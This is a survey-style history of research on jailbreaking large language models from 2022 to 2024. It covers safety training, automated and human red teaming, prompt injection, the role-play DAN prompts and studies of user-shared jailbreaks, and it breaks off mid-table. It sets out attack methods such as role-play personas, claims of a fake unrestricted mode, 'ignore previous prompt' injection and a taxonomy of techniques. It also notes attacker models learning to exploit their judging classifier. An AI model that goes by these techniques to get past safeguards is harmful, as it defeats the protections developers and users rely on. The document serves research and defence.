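# The history of research on jailbreaking large language models, 2022 to 2024

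## Chatbots trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The word comes from phones and game consoles, where it means removing limits that the manufacturer built in. An attacker who jailbreaks a language model usually leaves the model unchanged and alters only the input text. Research on jailbreaks hardly existed at the start of 2022, but it was a large field by the end of 2024.

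### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken largely from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no consistent habit of answering people. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that web text contains few instructions paired with responses, and that models that have only been pretrained also reproduce the bias and profanity of their sources.

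Instruction tuning addresses the first of these problems. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing language datasets, rephrased as plain instructions. The tuned model improved substantially on kinds of task that were not included in the tuning. With no worked examples in the prompt, it outperformed OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

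Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

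Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT followed the user's instructions in most cases, even when doing so could cause harm, and they left training it to refuse for later work. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Users didn't need to jailbreak such a model because they could get harmful output by asking for it.

Models learned to refuse from a second kind of feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gave crowdworkers two tasks. In one, they asked the model for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained on both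 sets of choices favoured polite refusals of harmful requests. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one set of choices did much worse than chance on the other. However, models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained for both aims.

Safety training, then, is training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The feedback need not come from people. In December 2022 Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) set out a method that drew its feedback on harmlessness from an AI model. By the middle of 2023 developers were stacking several techniques. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its model of that name, lists three:

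- Meta first collected hostile prompts along with safe answers to them, and had the model imitate those answers.
- It then trained a reward model specifically for safety and ran reinforcement learning against it, using harder hostile prompts.
- Finally it generated answers with an instruction to be safe and responsible placed in front of the prompt, and trained the model to give the same answers without that instruction.

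Safety training doesn't seem to remove a model's knowledge. After it, the larger models that Bai and colleagues trained did as well as before, or better, on nearly all their standard tests of ability. A safety-trained chatbot is therefore still capable but has learned to decline some requests, and a jailbreak works by getting around that learned refusal.

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

The review *SoK* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $M$ be a safety-trained model and $P$ a harmful request that $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to the request and submits $T(P)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, given $P$ and the response $M(T(P))$, returns "true", meaning that the response fulfils $P$. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. It is not shown $T(P)$, because the transformed text can hide what the attacker wanted.

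The definition depends heavily on the condition that $M$ would normally refuse $P$. For example, a chatbot might be trained to refuse all requests for knock-knock jokes. It declines when a user asks for one directly, but when the user asks for a scene in a play where a bored night porter tells one, it writes the scene, including the joke. The second request is a jailbreak, but it would be an ordinary request if sent to a chatbot without the joke rule.

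Now suppose the chatbot's maker pays a tester to spend a week looking for such requests, so that it can train the weakness away. The tester's work is red teaming: deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, usually in order to fix it. Red teaming names an activity and a jailbreak names an input, and red teams also turn up plenty of failures where no refusal stood in the way, such as a model that insults a polite user. (Research teams were already doing this, by hand and automatically, before ChatGPT came out.)

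Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. Willison (2022) coined the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside had posted some examples. A translation program built on GPT-3 joins the developer's fixed instruction to whatever text arrives. Goodside supplied a text that told the model to ignore the instruction and output a silly phrase, and it did. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on programs that paste a user's typing into a database command, so that the database runs part of the typing as code. GPT-3 wrongly followed the instruction in Goodside's text instead of the developer's, but it did nothing it had been trained to refuse.

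Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an outsider's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. Carlini and colleagues use the term for attacks on an honest user by a third party, such as the sender of an email that an AI assistant reads, and call it a jailbreak when a malicious user works against the developer's rules. Goodside's example does not fit this distinction, because the person typing was the attacker. People confused the two terms often enough that Willison (2024) published a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The post did not settle usage. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, file jailbreaking under prompt injection.

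An adversarial example, the oldest and broadest of these ideas, is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. For instance, an image classifier might label an altered photograph "ostrich" even though the photograph looks unchanged to people.

### Access and the success rate

The target model is the model under attack, and an attacker model is a language model that writes attacks on it. What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target. White-box access means access to the target's weights, the numbers set during training. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like anyone using a commercial chatbot. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any attacker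 can have white-box access to it.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ test requests $P_1, \dots, P_N$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests } P_i \text{ for which the judge returns "true"}}{N}.$$

If the judge counts an attack as obtaining compliance on 37 of 100 requests, the attack's success rate is 37%. A more lenient judge, an easier list of requests or more attempts per request will all raise the rate. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the judge and the requests were the same. Research on image classifiers has shared leaderboards, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that there is no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

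### Ten years of adversarial examples

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,$$

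with every pixel of $x+r$ kept within its valid range. They found such changes for every network and every image they tried. In one set of pictures the changes were too small to notice and the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random damage had nothing like this effect. Noise so heavy that people could hardly read a set of handwritten digits still left a network right about half the time, while on the adversarial digits built against it the network was never right.

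They also found that attacks can transfer, meaning that an attack built for one model also works on another. Digits altered to fool one network caused error rates of 2% to 87% on others. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs. Their explanation led to a fast way to generate adversarial examples, which could then be used in training as a defence. Later researchers learned to test such defences with adaptive attacks, which are chosen or adjusted for the particular model or defence.

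Text followed a few years later. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by topic, reading them letter by letter. Changing the last letter of "mood" in a story about the Soweto township moved the classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Trying every possible letter in every position would have been slow, so HotFlip estimated the effects from a single gradient computation. If $J$ is the classifier's loss (its measure of error), then swapping letter $a$ for letter $b$ at some position raises $J$ by roughly

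$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the input entries for the two letters at that position. The attack picks the swaps with the largest estimates. Allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when a success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Human readers sorting the altered stories lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Training on HotFlip's own examples brought its success rate down from 98% to 69%, which helped but hardly solved the problem.

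HotFlip needed a new search for each story. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that would work on any input. They adapted HotFlip's estimate to swap whole tokens, and at each step chose the swap that most reduced the loss for the wrong answer they wanted, averaged over a batch of examples. Putting three odd words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. The same method found a nonsense string that made GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce racist text whatever the user had written. A string built on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

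Jailbreak research later adopted most of this design. A universal attack is one attack text that works across many requests. An adversarial suffix is a string found by optimisation and added to a request to make refusal less likely. The 2019 triggers closely resembled both, but GPT-2 had no safety training, so there was no refusal to overcome.

### Why chatbots were a different problem

Text is harder to optimise than an image. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a thousandth, and so can follow the gradient in thousands of tiny steps, each of which yields a valid image. Tokens are discrete, so there is no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient can still suggest which token swaps look promising, but it estimates the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large change, so the estimate may be wrong. Trying every string is infeasible, because a vocabulary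 of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the best existing text attacks could make several models produce toxic words by altering up to 30 tokens. When those tokens came after the question, the stronger attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training. The low figure is better evidence that the attacks were weak than that Vicuna was robust, because the same attacks also failed on test cases where the researchers had made sure that a working input existed. On models that accept pictures as well as text, the researchers found it easy to attack by altering the picture instead.

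Jailbreaks also have a different goal from attacks on classifiers, which try to cause an error that anyone can check. A jailbreak tries to make a model produce something it is able to produce but has learned to withhold. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the consequences in *Position*. Image researchers had to limit how much an attack could alter a picture, because if a picture of a cat is turned into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Such a limit makes no sense for jailbreaks, because developers want no harmful output for any input, so the attacker may write anything, at any length. Success also became a matter of opinion, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers still need some common sense about which inputs count. If a user types in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, a careless judge would call that a success, but it reveals no new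 weakness. Jailbreaks also depend on the model's abilities, which earlier attackers could ignore, because an attacker can't extract instructions that the model is unable to produce.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests and that it would still sometimes respond to harmful ones. Within eight months researchers had several safety-trained models to attack:

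- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to use and open to black-box attacks by anyone with an account.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude on the same day. Both companies kept the weights to themselves.
- **By June 2023:** Vicuna, a chatbot made by further training of Meta's LLaMA model, was publicly available and already serving as a target for white-box attacks.
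- **July 2023:** Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions that had gone through its full safety training, with weights that researchers could download.

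## Automated and human testing in 2022, before ChatGPT

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic each published a large study in which they tried to make their own chatbots misbehave. DeepMind used a language model to write the attacks, while Anthropic paid people to write them. Later researchers trace automated attacks on chatbots back to the DeepMind study. It is less clear whether jailbreak research also began there, because the chatbot DeepMind attacked had not been trained to refuse requests.

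### One model questions another

Finding a chatbot's failures by hand is slow, and testers miss things. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company said that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, proposed using a language model to write the test questions, so that testers could try hundreds of thousands of them. Their procedure, published in February 2022, has three steps:

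1. An attacker model writes a question $x$.
2. The target model writes a reply $y$.
3. A classifier $r(x, y)$ estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. An estimate of at least 50% counts as a failure.

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, which had only been pretrained. DeepMind made the chatbot by putting a hand-written text in front of every conversation. The text described Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive, and included a sample conversation in which it declined to say which of two presidents was better. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different text in front. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. None of the three steps requires access to the target's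 weights, so outsiders could use the method too.

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of generating questions with the attacker model. In the simplest, zero-shot generation, they gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Repeating this produced half a million different questions, many of them small talk about jobs, families and hobbies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive, a rate of 3.7%. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the classifier agreed with the human labels in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue only about 85% of the time.

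The other three methods built on these results. In few-shot generation, the researchers added five of the zero-shot questions to the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and had the attacker model continue the list. In supervised learning, they trained the attacker model further on the questions that had worked. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model from the supervised stage again, with a reward that rose with the classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be offensive.

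Reinforcement learning can collapse onto a single output that earns a high reward. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training minimised

$$\alpha \, D_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha) \, L_{\text{RL}}.$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the model towards higher rewards. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained three versions with different penalties.

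The table compares the methods with questions that people wrote for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of others from the same source, so a lower figure means more varied questions.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
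| Few-shot generation | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker model trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to keep asking Gopher what it would do if nobody could see it, which often drew an offensive answer. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by people. People's questions were more openly provocative, and more than a third were themselves offensive. An attacker model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the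 large one at zero-shot and few-shot generation, so an attacker didn't need a model as big as the target.

Many of the failures pointed to a cause that DeepMind could fix. For example, Gopher often told a joke about dyslexic people, and the researchers found the joke 546 times in its training text. They also looked for harms other than offensive language. Of the replies to the half-million questions, 1,709 copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the researchers had the attacker model ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and in one case Gopher gave a hospital's number as its own. In longer conversations with a hostile attacker model, offensive replies grew more common as the exchange went on and were more likely after earlier offensive replies.

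### Why difficult questions become repetitive

Testers want questions that are likely to make the target fail and diverse enough to uncover many kinds of failure. Rewarding an attacker model only for causing failures does not encourage diversity. Suppose it can ask two kinds of question, one that works 40% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. Asking both equally often gives a success rate of 25%, while asking only the first kind gives 40%, so training pushes the model to drop the second. The testers then learn nothing about the weakness that the second kind exposes. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves more of its variety but also limits the success rate.

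Perez and colleagues accepted this trade-off and suggested using several methods together, including zero-shot questions for broad coverage and reinforcement learning to imitate a determined attacker.

Later researchers tried to get both at once. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty, an idea from research on how robots and game-playing programs explore. Their attacker model learned to maximise the average of

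$$R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x).$$

$R(y)$ is the classifier's toxicity score for the reply, and the second term is again a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third term rewards the attacker model for being less predictable, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that it writes question $x$. The terms $B_i(x)$ reward a question for differing from all earlier ones in wording and meaning. The constants $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set the weights of these terms. A question is less novel once the model has generated it, so repeating it earns less and less reward.

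Against GPT-2, this method elicited toxic text about as often as plain reinforcement learning did, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, it elicited toxic text more often and with more varied prompts. Making the attacker model's sampling more random, or strengthening the penalty, did not work as well.

Hong and colleagues also reported 196 prompts that made the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 produce toxic replies, but the examples they printed are weak evidence. The questions in them were harmless, so Llama 2 had no reason to refuse. When asked about the best time it had ever had playing college football, it politely replied that college football was not a real activity. The classifier gave this reply a 51% probability of being toxic, and gave 88% to a similarly polite and confused reply about a Chinese cook. The attacker model seems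 to have found mistakes in the classifier.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first used a language model to produce thousands of attack goals, such as obtaining instructions for a particular crime, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker model to pursue whichever goal it was given. In the multi-step versions, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

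The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which had safety training. Reinforcement learning in the style of Perez and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time but scored only 0.02 for diversity, where higher is better. The curiosity method succeeded 69% of the time, with large differences between runs, and scored 0.08 for diversity. OpenAI's two multi-step versions succeeded 79% and 86% of the time, with diversity scores of 0.14 and 0.15. Attacks from a model that had only been prompted were the most varied, at 0.24, but succeeded only 1% of the time.

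These success rates were measured with a moderation classifier, which is a lenient judge because it counts unsafe content of any kind. Beutel and colleagues also checked whether the replies met the specific goal given to the attacker model. By that test, the older method succeeded 0% of the time, the curiosity method 1% and the multi-step versions 3%. A version trained to make a single attempt did best, at 15%. The attacker models had mostly learned to trigger the classifier rather than meet their goals. OpenAI's method therefore reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, and *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) still described most existing methods as struggling to balance effectiveness and diversity.

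### Attacks written by people

In September 2022, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. As in the earlier Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues, workers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, to provide data for a reward model. Seeing two replies also gave them two chances to catch a failure. At the end of each conversation, they rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks and released them for other researchers to study.

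The workers did not know which model they were talking to. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- The plain model saw one sample conversation, to make it answer like an assistant.
- The prompted model learned from 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies at each turn, and the worker saw only the two that the reward model rated least harmful.
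- The RLHF model was the prompted model after reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought their replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one, which surprised the researchers because they had earlier found that the same kind of prompting reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts were less hostile than people who could adapt during a conversation.

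Ganguli and colleagues based the finding about size on a single measure, the reward model's rating of the most harmful reply in each conversation. As they pointed out, Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on this same rating, so a larger model's better score may partly reflect better training for that measure. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

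People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations and compared their ratings with those of the original attackers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.32 for the original five-point ratings and 0.49 when they were reduced to yes or no. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers had the expertise to tell whether instructions for making a bomb or a drug were any good.

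In the reviewed sample, the most common attacks sought discriminatory or hateful language, help with violence, bullying, and advice on unethical but non-violent acts such as lying and cheating. Attacks of the last kind succeeded more often than the others, perhaps because they were subtler.

Like DeepMind's attacker model, people repeated themselves when they had an incentive to. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by using a template that asked for an insult, changing only the target group and the letter it had to start with. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

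The released attacks also did not include an important technique that Anthropic's researchers called a "roleplay attack". In informal tests inside the company, they asked an RLHF model to play a malevolent character, and it did so and produced offensive text. ChatGPT users soon relied heavily on the same technique.

### Prompt optimisation and prompt injection

Later papers sometimes cite Perez and colleagues alongside "Deng et al. 2022". This is most likely *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), published in May of that year. It also used reinforcement learning to write prompts, but for ordinary tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A few added words can greatly improve a language model's performance on such a task, and Deng and colleagues wanted to find the best words automatically. If $x$ is the input, $z$ a prompt of $T$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$,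 and $R$ a score for how well the model's output $y(z, x)$ does the task, the problem is

$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{V}^T} R\big(y(z, x)\big).$$

The researchers added a small trainable layer to a frozen language model and used it to choose prompts one token at a time. They gave it a higher reward when the prompt improved the performance of the model performing the task. The method needs only black-box access to that task model. Across seven datasets of reviews and news stories, five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by hand.

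The best prompts were often gibberish. Forcing them to be fluent made them worse at rewriting text in a different style. Prompts found for one model also worked on others, and those found for a small model often did as well or better on a larger one.

None of these tasks involved a refusal. Deng and colleagues treated adversarial prompts as a nuisance and designed their reward to avoid strings that made a classifier give every input the same label. Still, their results showed that a short, meaningless string could steer several models. Researchers found this again in 2023 when they optimised strings to overcome refusals.

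Two researchers named Perez published on attacks in 2022, which is another source of confusion. In November, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a study of prompt injection in applications built on GPT-3. It examined goal hijacking, which is what Riley Goodside did to the translation program, and prompt leaking, which makes an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) lists, among early jailbreaks, an attack by "Perez et al." that made models disregard their earlier instructions, a description that fits the November paper and not DeepMind's.

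### The link to later jailbreaks

Two papers give some support for tracing the field back to DeepMind. Hong and colleagues call the DeepMind study by Perez and colleagues seminal for automated red teaming with reinforcement learning, and Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) begin their account of automated attacks with it in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Other papers give jailbreaks a different origin. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) introduces the practice by citing a 2022 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and two papers from 2023. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), many academic studies drew on Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected user-written prompts.

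The second account fits the definition of a jailbreak better, because Gopher had not been trained to refuse and had only its introductory text. The attacker model also had no particular request to get past Gopher, since any offensive reply counted as a success, even to an innocent question. The closest thing to a jailbreak was a few replies in which Gopher mentioned its rules and then broke them. In one, it wrote that its creators had told it to avoid opinions on political and social issues, then gave its opinion of Elon Musk.

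Anthropic's study came closer to jailbreak research because 7,871 of its attacks, about a fifth, targeted models trained for safety with RLHF. The role-play attacks its researchers found would count as jailbreaks by any later definition.

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind looked for natural questions because real users might ask something similar. They considered the nonsense strings found by earlier gradient-based searches less useful for understanding why a model failed, though later jailbreak researchers were willing to use such strings if they worked. DeepMind wanted to find failures before release, so that developers could remove bad training examples, rewrite the introductory text or train the model further.

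Later researchers kept the basic procedure, in which one model writes an attack, another answers it and a judge scores the answer. In 2023, however, each attacker model started from a specific request that the target would refuse. As before, a model trained or guided by an automatic judge could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Perez and colleagues expected outsiders to adopt their method, and warned that it could be used to attack commercial models automatically and on a large scale. They wrote that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a developer has to defend against every possible attack, and that attacks built on one model often transfer to another. They thought developers would keep some advantages, because companies limit how many questions outsiders can send, outsiders usually can't see the training data, and developers can test a model before releasing it.

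## Jailbreaks written by users, and the studies of them

Within hours of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks for it. They posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, where others copied the wording, changed it and posted their own results. An attack was usually a few sentences of ordinary English, so users didn't need the model's weights or programming skills. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) report in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* that the same thing happened each time a large technology company released a new model. Even professional red teams collected techniques from Twitter. Most academic studies of the prompts appeared from about May 2023 onward.

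### What DAN relied on

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, trace its popularity to Reddit posts from 2022 and later web articles. Users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who was free of OpenAI's rules, and then addressed their request to the character. They repeated throughout the prompt that the rules did not apply. Some versions gave the character points and deducted some for each refusal. The points existed only in the prompt, so losing them had no real consequence for ChatGPT, but users kept the points system in many later versions.

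This was close to the role-play attack that Anthropic's researchers had tried on their own model earlier in 2022. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of such a prompt mattered by taking the most effective of 448 jailbreaks they had collected online and changing one element at a time. Renaming the character made little difference. Removing either the statements that the character had no morals or the instruction never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. Without the demand for detailed answers, the prompt still got past refusals about as often, but the answers were less useful to an attacker. The experiment covered only one prompt, but the researchers had also noticed that many DAN variants differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well.

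Users numbered their revisions of DAN like software releases. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared several versions on ChatGPT in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, version 7.0 succeeded 196 times, and version 9.0, dated 6 March 2023, succeeded 200 times.

### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, for about an hour each. They started with the people who posted most about attacking language models, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, students, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed stock at a cannabis farm. Riley Goodside and Simon Willison, who had drawn attention to prompt injection in September 2022, took part. So did Zvi Mowshowitz, who had blogged about the jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first day.

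The participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and two called it jailbreaking, while others preferred words such as "alchemy" and "spellcasting". Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described trying out an idle question and getting stuck on it for an hour or two. Some treated it as a game, trying to make the model recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Many were worried about the technology, and one wanted the public to see that the companies' controls would fail against a clever opponent. A few hoped to find work in the field, and some enjoyed the attention their posts received.

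From the interviews, Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 35 techniques, which they grouped into 12 strategies of five broad kinds:

| Kind | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; style | Writing the request as computer code |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Starting with a small request and asking for slightly more each time |
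| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | Having the model pretend to be a computer without restrictions |
| Fiction | Switching genre; redirecting a story; role play | Asking for a poem instead of instructions |
| Stratagems | Repeated attempts; asking the model for help | Asking again until a different answer appears |

During the study, participants saw developers block some of these techniques from one week to the next, and by publication many no longer worked on the most popular models. Few participants kept organised records of what they had tried, so much of the community's knowledge remained in scattered screenshots.

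Inie and colleagues defined the activity as non-malicious, but this follows partly from their choice of participants. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and as they acknowledged, anyone doing something illegal was unlikely to tell them. Snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests the next, also tends to stay within one social circle. One participant thought the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most. The researchers stopped when further interviews added little, but the interviews may have become repetitive because participants had learned the same tricks from one another. The sample also included few women, as only four of the twelve people approached who were not men agreed to an interview. The study is a good source for what early jailbreakers did and how they thought about it, but not for how common each motive or technique was among users in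 general.

### How the prompts spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the prompts users wrote. They first published their work in August 2023 and later extended it to the end of that year. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, three prompt-sharing websites, two public datasets and six groups on Discord, a chat service where many groups are invitation-only. They collected 15,140 prompts and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

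The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters appeared on websites such as FlowGPT. Jailbreak Chat, a site where users voted on which prompts worked, stopped updating in May. A new type of jailbreak usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some Discord users tried to slow the spread by asking others not to post their prompts in public, where OpenAI might notice them. One type took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

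To see which jailbreak prompts were variants of each other, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks then divided the 1,405 prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger families.

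The original DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widespread family. It first appeared in the data on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. Later families were often more elaborate. In one, users falsely told ChatGPT that it had a developer mode without restrictions, and in another they hid the request inside a fictional world. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of its models. Users may have been adding text to get around new safeguards, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

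These records are good evidence of how jailbreaks spread, how long they lasted and how inventive their writers were, but much weaker evidence of harm. Most of the prompts were wrappers to which users added their own requests, and the researchers had no record of those requests. The researchers could count the accounts that posted jailbreaks, but not the people who copied them without posting. Even if someone used a jailbreak to get instructions for a crime, the instructions might have been wrong or easy to find elsewhere, or the person might never have used them. Measuring the harm would require the companies' usage logs or investigations of actual crimes. Shen and colleagues cite research that found underground criminal services using jailbreaks, so some people meant to do harm, but that finding doesn't measure how much they did.

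### How well the shared prompts worked

Shen and colleagues then tested the prompts with requests of their own. They took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted, including malware, fraud, political lobbying and tailored legal advice, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions about each. From each of the 11 larger families they chose five jailbreaks. They put every question to each model five times with every jailbreak, which made

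$$13 \times 30 \times 5 \times 11 \times 5 = 107{,}250$$

tests per model. An attack succeeded if the response answered the question. The judge was ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model, which agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400 responses. ChatGLM was also one of the six targets, so it judged its own answers as well.

| Target model | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success with the best jailbreaks |
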